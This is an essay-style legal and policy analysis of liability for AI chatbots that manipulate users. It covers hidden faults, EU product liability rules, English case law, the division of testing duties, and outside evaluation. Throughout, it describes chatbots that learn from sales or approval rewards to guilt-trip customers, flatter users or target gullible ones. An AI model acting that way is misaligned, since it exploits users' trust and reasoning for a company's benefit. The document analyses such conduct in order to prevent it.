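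The Hand formula already reflects part of the reason to take more care with hidden faults. Suppose a fault would cause $20 million of harm if users noticed it within days and $100 million if they never noticed it. If the fault has a 10% chance of occurring, the expected loss is $2 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. Spending $8 million to prevent the fault by changing the model's rewards is therefore worthwhile only if users would never notice it. A court that uses the $100 million figure has already counted the extra harm from the fault being hidden, and would count it twice if it also raised the standard of care for that reason.

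Fairness also matters, and the formula leaves it out. A person who cannot check what a company is doing to them depends on its good faith, much as a patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon. It seems unfair for the company to profit from that dependence and then use it as an excuse.

If a firm pays its financial advisers on commission and cannot listen to their calls, some clients may end up with unsuitable pensions. The firm could truthfully say that it had no way of knowing which advisers were pressing their clients, but this would be a poor excuse because it chose to pay commission. It could have paid salaries, or phoned a sample of clients a month later to ask what they thought they had bought. Commission might be defensible if supervisors could hear every call and stop the worst selling, so the firm's inability to check calls is a reason not to pay commission.

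A developer that rewards a chatbot for sales is in a similar position but has somewhat less excuse, because it cannot sensibly share the blame with the chatbot as the firm can with an adviser. The developer can also replay a conversation a thousand times with one detail changed, which the firm cannot do with a telephone call.

The comparison is weaker for a developer that rewards user approval. Commission is a familiar cause of hard selling, but users often approve of answers because the answers are good, so the developer has a better excuse for originally choosing that reward. It loses much of that excuse once its own staff report that the model has started to gush.

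### Objections to requiring more care

Harm that nobody has detected may not exist. A company could spend $8 million protecting people from a fault its chatbot never had, so it is fair to ask where the 10% estimate came from. A good estimate might rest on the company's record, if two of its last twenty updates had proved manipulative, or on a reward audit in which replies that used guilt scored higher than honest advice. Experiments on groups of users can also reveal harm that no single reply shows, such as extra warranty sales after a line about newborns.

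A clean result from a weak test does little to rebut such evidence. Out of 1,000 updates like the one in the example, 100 would contain the fault. A test that catches 10% of faults and raises no false alarms would pass 90 of these along with the 900 sound ones. The chance of a fault in an update that passed would be 90 ÷ 990, or about 9.1%, barely lower than the original 10%. But the objection succeeds if the company has no evidence of a cause and well-run experiments with people find no effect, because suspicion alone does not justify spending $8 million.

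The argument may also apply too broadly. Shoppers seldom notice how music affects what they buy, and readers seldom notice how a novelist wins their sympathy for a murderer. If all unnoticed influence called for exceptional care, shops would have to take such care in choosing music, even though it is the same for everyone and does not adapt to a customer's grief or debts. The argument therefore needs limits. It seems reasonable to apply it only where the possible harm is serious or widespread and there is some known pressure towards manipulation, such as a reward for sales.

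Human salespeople also adapt, so the argument applies to commission selling as well as chatbots, which seems acceptable. Making developers answer for every strong feeling their products cause would be less acceptable. Ramakrishnan warns that a general duty not to cause severe emotional distress could make a developer liable for retiring a model that users had become very attached to. A duty limited to manipulation would avoid most of that problem, because withdrawing a product does not usually bypass anyone's reasoning.

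A third objection is that people will lose useful products. A chatbot that helps people stop smoking might remind users of their children and ask how they will feel tomorrow if they smoke tonight. Its developer may not be able to tell which of these messages give users a reason to stop and which merely make them feel ashamed. If the developer delayed release until it could tell, some people would go on smoking and die of it.

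Ramakrishnan points out that even a negligence rule may discourage developers from releasing useful abilities, since courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early, as negligence law already allows.

This objection is strong against holding products back but weak against less burdensome precautions. The developer of the smoking chatbot could ask users at the start how hard they want it to push, and let them change their answer at any time. Users who have asked to be nagged have less reason to complain about it. Holding back the warranty chatbot would not deprive customers of a comparable benefit, since they can get the same facts from a version that the shop does not reward for sales.

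### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

Under the 1985 European directive on product liability, the maker of a defective product had to pay for injuries the product caused, even if the maker had been careful. But the directive included a development-risk defence, which let a maker escape liability if it proved that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

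The European Court of Justice interpreted this defence narrowly in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The European Commission had complained that the British version turned strict liability into negligence, because it made liability depend on what makers of similar products might be expected to discover. The court dismissed the complaint because British judges could still read the statute in line with the directive. But it held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew or what its industry usually did.

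The only concession was that the knowledge must have been accessible. As an example of inaccessible research, the court's adviser had described a study published only in Chinese, in a local journal in Manchuria. Research on manipulative chatbots is much easier to find, because most of it is in English and free to read online. A company could not use the defence merely because its competitors did not test for manipulation either.

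### The infected blood case

The 1997 ruling left open what happens when everyone knows about a danger but nobody can tell which products have it. England's High Court faced that question in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001). The 114 claimants, who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products, sued under the British statute that implemented the 1985 directive, so they did not have to prove negligence.

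Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis, but no screening test for the virus was available until 1989, according to the law institute BIICL's summary of *A and Others v National Blood Authority and another*. The blood authority argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, not perfectly clean blood. It also pointed out that hospitals needed blood, so it could not withdraw its product as a commercial firm might.

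Mr Justice Burton ruled for the claimants. In his view, the defence protects makers from liability for unknown dangers so that they are not afraid to innovate. Once a danger is known, a maker that cannot tell which of its products are defective "continues to produce and supply at his own risk". Even an occasional fault can qualify for the defence before anyone knows about it, but not afterwards.

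In case his reading of the law was wrong, Burton also considered the precautions that had been available. One was indirect testing, which looks for other signs that tend to accompany infection. He concluded that the authorities should have introduced it by March 1988, and the new screening test by March 1990. Routine screening in Britain began only in September 1991. According to Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, his view was that people should take a measure that reduces risk unless its disadvantages outweigh its advantages.

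The screening test detected about 90% of donations infected with the most common type of the virus, but only about 30% of those infected with other types. The most common type accounted for roughly 40% of infections, so the test would have caught a little over half of all infected donations (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%). Burton did not think these limits were a good enough reason to do without the test.

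The ruling weakens a developer's defence that the harm was hard to detect, because manipulation is a known danger and an AI company usually has more freedom than a blood service to delay its product. Burton accepted that the public might accept a risk it fully understood, so a company could argue that everyone knows chatbots flatter people. But he gave no weight to what doctors had known about infected blood, because they had not told patients. By the same reasoning, a company could not rely on what AI researchers know about sycophancy.

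The comparison has limits. An infected bag of blood differed from the bags the authority meant to supply, whereas a tendency to flatter is usually part of the whole model. Burton expected cases about a product's standard design to be more complicated. Later English judges, beginning with *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), have also been more willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided a defect. And because the blood case concerned strict liability, it establishes who should pay for hidden defects without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

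British law may change. The consultation for the Law Commission's *Product liability* project closes on 14 January 2027.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and makes clear that software is a product, including AI that people use over the internet. Its official text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected in May 2026, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, but if a company substantially modifies an existing chatbot through an update after that date, the modified version counts as a new product.

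The development-risk defence still exists but is narrower. It now covers the period when the product is under the maker's control, and a company controls its software for as long as it can supply updates. If, a year after launch, researchers publish a way to find a fault, the company probably cannot rely on what was known at launch. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny makers the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they can justify them in the public interest.

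One of the directive's recitals, especially relevant to trained models, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The company therefore cannot escape liability simply by saying that nobody programmed its chatbot to manipulate anyone.

The new rules also ease the burden on claimants when technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove. If a claimant shows that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the harm, the court must presume that point unless the company rebuts it. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. Courts must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when legally required to.

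These rules will not help some victims of manipulation, however. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If a chatbot worsened a man's mania, he might recover money he lost as a result, but a healthy parent who overpaid for a warranty could not. The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product, so a company might argue that its chatbot's advice is information, like the contents of an e-book.

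Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member of the European Parliament remarked, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The point is fair, but manipulation can be much harder to detect than an exploding charger.

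### A malfunction rule for negligence

American negligence law generally requires victims to show what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself or confirming the obviously false beliefs of someone in psychosis. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for either side. The exception is not existing law, but many states have a similar rule for defective products.

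The idea comes from the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels seldom fall out of windows otherwise. Ramakrishnan thinks an egregious malfunction supports a similar inference, that the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

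Under one proposed rule, a court could define a malfunction in two ways. It could ask whether the behaviour would have been a serious crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person had done it, or whether the behaviour violated a clear expectation of safety. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

The rule would help victims who cannot find an expert witness. Few people outside the AI companies understand their models well, and many who do once worked for those companies, hold shares in them or need their permission to study the models. One objection is that victims would have less reason to uncover evidence of wrongdoing that regulators and the public can use. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a good claim pay for an investigation on everyone else's behalf. He adds that victims already have strong reasons to investigate,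 since the early suits against OpenAI contain detailed allegations about rushed testing.

The rule fits hidden manipulation badly. The inference of carelessness is strong only if a careful developer would probably have found the fault or prevented it in some other way. A developer could rebut that inference by showing that good tests had missed the fault and that changing the rewards would have cost more than the harm it averted. The victim also has to show a clear malfunction, and most juries will not see a polite sentence about a newborn's clothes as one.

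## Who must test, and whether liability discourages it

A shop is much more likely to pay a large developer for access to a general language model than to train its own. The shop then adds its own instructions, so both companies influence what its chatbot tells customers. If the chatbot guilt-trips a new parent, each company can blame the other.

### Dividing the duties

Suppose the shop builds its warranty chatbot this way. It instructs the model to "promote the extended warranty" and connects it to the shop's order records. The two companies can see and change different things:

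| | Model developer | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Can audit and change them | Cannot see them |
| Sales instructions | Can forbid some kinds in its terms of use | Writes them |
| Customers | Knows very little about them | Knows what they bought, cancelled and complained about |
| Conversations | May keep copies for a time, often with limits on reading them | Can keep and read them all |

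Only the developer can audit the rewards, but the shop alone can decide whether to push warranties, and it is best placed to read transcripts and notice cancellations.

Some faults appear only when the model and the instructions are combined. The model might guilt-trip customers in one conversation in 1,000 when told to help, but in 80 in 1,000 when told to sell. A developer that tested only instructions to help would miss the higher rate, and so would a shop that assumed the developer had tested everything. It makes sense for the developer to test typical sales instructions first, because one test serves all its business customers. If 10,000 shops each spent $5,000 on the same test, they would spend $50 million to learn what the developer could have told them for perhaps $100,000. Each shop would then need only a small test of its own instructions and products. This works only if the developer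 shares its results. If it won't, the shop should test more thoroughly or find another supplier.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers only developers of the most capable models, but it supports a similar division. Signatories must test a model under conditions that match its expected use and help companies that build on it report serious incidents. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with those companies. These duties concern systemic risks, so they would not protect the parent who overpaid for a warranty. But a developer that sells shops access to a model should expect them to use it for selling.

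A company that builds a companion app owes its users more than the shop does. It may know their ages, store months of memories about them and decide how the companion responds to a goodbye. The model's developer may see only separate requests and be unable to tell that sixty of them came from the same widower. The app company therefore has to do any study that follows users over months. If it trains the model further to keep people talking, it also has to audit the reward used in that training, which did not exist when the developer did its audit. A company such as OpenAI, which trains models and runs its own chatbot, has both sets of duties.

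Each company also needs to make particular people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to comply with the Code is to give the monitoring job to an executive who does not run research or product development. A shop could follow the same principle by not letting its head of sales decide alone whether the warranty chatbot is ready.

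### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer then can't see most of the conversations, withdraw a faulty version from other people's computers or stop a shop from training the model to raise sales. Since the developer can do little after release, it should test more beforehand. One useful test would be to train a copy on simulated sales and see how quickly it learns to pressure customers. The Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by further training. It also lists delaying the download and offering more limited access first as an example of a safety measure.

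Anyone who modifies an open-weight model should test what they have changed, because the original developer's results may no longer apply. Hermes-3 and Meta's own chat model, for example, differed on the peanut-cookie question. A hobbyist who shares a modified model with a few dozen people owes much less than a company that sells a companion built on one, but can at least state what they changed and what they did not test.

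Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released open-weight models, but *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, lists neither as a signatory. The Code's terms on safeguards therefore do not bind them.

### What a small company owes

The Code has lighter terms for small and medium-sized companies. They may assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee, report on each model in less detail, and ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The Office may also exempt them from some reporting. But a small signatory must still test its model and cannot release one whose risk is unacceptable. Few small companies build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, but reducing paperwork before reducing testing is a sensible principle for other companies too.

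The number of users matters more than the number of employees, and a company with thirty employees may have millions of users. If a $100,000 test averts $1 of expected harm per user, it is worth running for an app with 20 million users but not for one with 2,000. If those 2,000 users are depressed teenagers, though, and the test averts $100 of expected harm for each, it averts $200,000 in total, and the company should run it.

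Lack of money is a poor excuse for skipping a test that is worth its cost, because the company can choose a less risky product. A start-up that can't afford to test an AI companion for teenagers could build a homework planner instead. Companies can also save money by starting with published tests, such as DarkBench for manipulation or VERA-MH for suicide risk.

### How liability can reward ignorance

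Although he defends negligence liability, Ramakrishnan thinks that liability of any kind can discourage companies from looking for dangers. If a product hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use the company's test records to show that the product can cause such harm and that the company knew about the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had this incentive not to test. Ramakrishnan suspects that it is stronger for AI developers, because in the United States they face little of the regulatory pressure to test that makers of cars and chemicals face.

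The update in the earlier example had a 10% chance of a $100 million fault, and a $2 million test would catch half of such faults. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses on average, because many never sue and others can't prove their case, a company that skips the test expects to pay 0.10 × 0.2 × $100 million = $2 million in damages.

If the company runs the test and repairs the faults it finds, it halves the chance of releasing a faulty update. But the test records might help victims of the remaining faults recover twice as much. The company would then still expect to pay $2 million in damages, so the $2 million test would leave it worse off, even though it spared users $5 million of expected harm.

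The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack. If the attacker used a model through the developer's online service, the developer's logs may help prove it. If the attacker downloaded the model, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used, so the developer has a reason to offer downloads, the more dangerous form of release. A chatbot company that deletes its transcripts every night could gain a similar advantage.

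Strict liability would not remove the disincentive to test. Victims would still have to show that the product had hurt them, and the company's test records could help them do so. Those records could still expose the company to punitive damages.

### Making it costly not to look

Test records can also help a company in court. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI argued that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health. A company that had run no tests could not make that argument. Negligence liability therefore gives companies a reason to test well, since doing so may protect them. This incentive is weaker for companies that expect bad results, though they most need to test.

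Courts can reduce the advantage a developer gains from ignorance by treating that ignorance as a fault, as the expert standard in *Borel* already does. They could also treat refusing to test for fear of the results as recklessness and award punitive damages. That motive is hard to prove, because a manager who refuses a test out of fear is unlikely to put that reason in writing.

A victim also has to show that a test would have prevented the injury, which is hard if nobody ran one. American courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this rule to untested chatbots, companies would benefit less from having no test results.

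Legislatures could go further. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that harm someone after failing to investigate or to hire independent evaluators. In the update example, with triple damages, a company that skipped the test would expect to pay $6 million, compared with $4 million if it tested. He doubts that changing liability alone would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check.

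### Protecting honest reports

Signatories to the Code have 10 days to report a death in which their model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop a victim's lawyer from using the facts in it, and a European code cannot control what evidence an American court will accept.

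American law gives hospitals stronger protection. Since 2005, the reports they prepare for patient safety organisations have generally been privileged, so malpractice lawyers cannot use them, though they can still get patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of what went wrong while still letting victims obtain transcripts and raw test results. If the rule protected everything in a report, a company could hide damaging evidence by reporting it.

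Employees need protection too, because they may know about a test that managers refused to run. The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. It offers these only as examples, but a separate EU law also protects whistleblowers.

Requiring tests is a more direct solution, because no company can then gain an advantage by skipping them. But the law has to specify what companies must test for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the measure, which is not the same as testing its model for manipulation.

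A company can also comply with a vague requirement by ending its tests early. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers choose when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders spot a company that stopped testing just as the results became worrying.

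### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators are useful partly because they have less reason to avoid bad news. Under the Code, developers must test their models themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether to release the model.

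The evaluators should receive:

- adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its recorded reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards,
- information such as relevant training data and earlier test results,
- enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, and
- enough computing power and engineering support.

In twenty business days, evaluators can run thousands of simulated conversations, but they cannot find out whether a companion app makes widowers lonelier over six months. Someone has to start that study earlier or continue it after release. The Code also does not specifically mention reward signals, so evaluators who want to audit them may have to argue that these signals are relevant training data.

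The Code bars companies from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a model after release or publish their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. The ban protects evaluators from lawsuits, but a company could still choose a friendlier evaluator for its next test.

Ramakrishnan's worry about expert witnesses with ties to AI companies applies to evaluators too, because former employees of those companies founded many of the leading evaluation groups. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Scores could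 expose financial ties, but a legal right of access would do more to reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies' goodwill.

### What outsiders have tested and companies have disclosed

Outsiders have often tested for manipulation, but mostly in models the public could already use, as in DarkBench, CogManip and SAFE-Teen. There is little public evidence of independent testing for manipulation before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that even evaluators who work with developers have usually tested versions of a model through an API, without access to the company's live internal systems.

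In an embedded assessment, evaluators work on site or remotely with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one for frontier AI in March 2026, and the AI Office has asked for expert advice on such assessments in its *Call for participants*. When assessing manipulation, embedded evaluators could examine how a company weighted its rewards and whether managers saw its testers' warnings.

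Google DeepMind had outside groups test Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods, and its report describes their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On manipulation, Google DeepMind concluded that the model influenced people more than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it had not reached the company's risk threshold. That threshold concerns harmful outcomes, so a model could often use guilt to influence people and still stay below it.

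Companies have sometimes released models without the safety reports people expected. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, despite earlier promises of transparency. Google said it had tested the model and would publish a report. Experts criticised the card it eventually published as too thin, and Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar complaints.

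Disclosure has improved since then, at least on manipulation, which Google and xAI both now report on. But companies still largely decide who checks their work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer only 10% on third-party vetting of its test methods, because it had made no firm commitment to regular vetting. An April 2026 commentary on *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with little external accountability.

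OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because, as Fortune reported, it did not consider the model a "frontier model". That is a poor way to decide which models to test for manipulation, since even the small model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out gullible users. It may be reasonable for deciding which models to test for help with biological weapons, which weaker models are less likely to provide.
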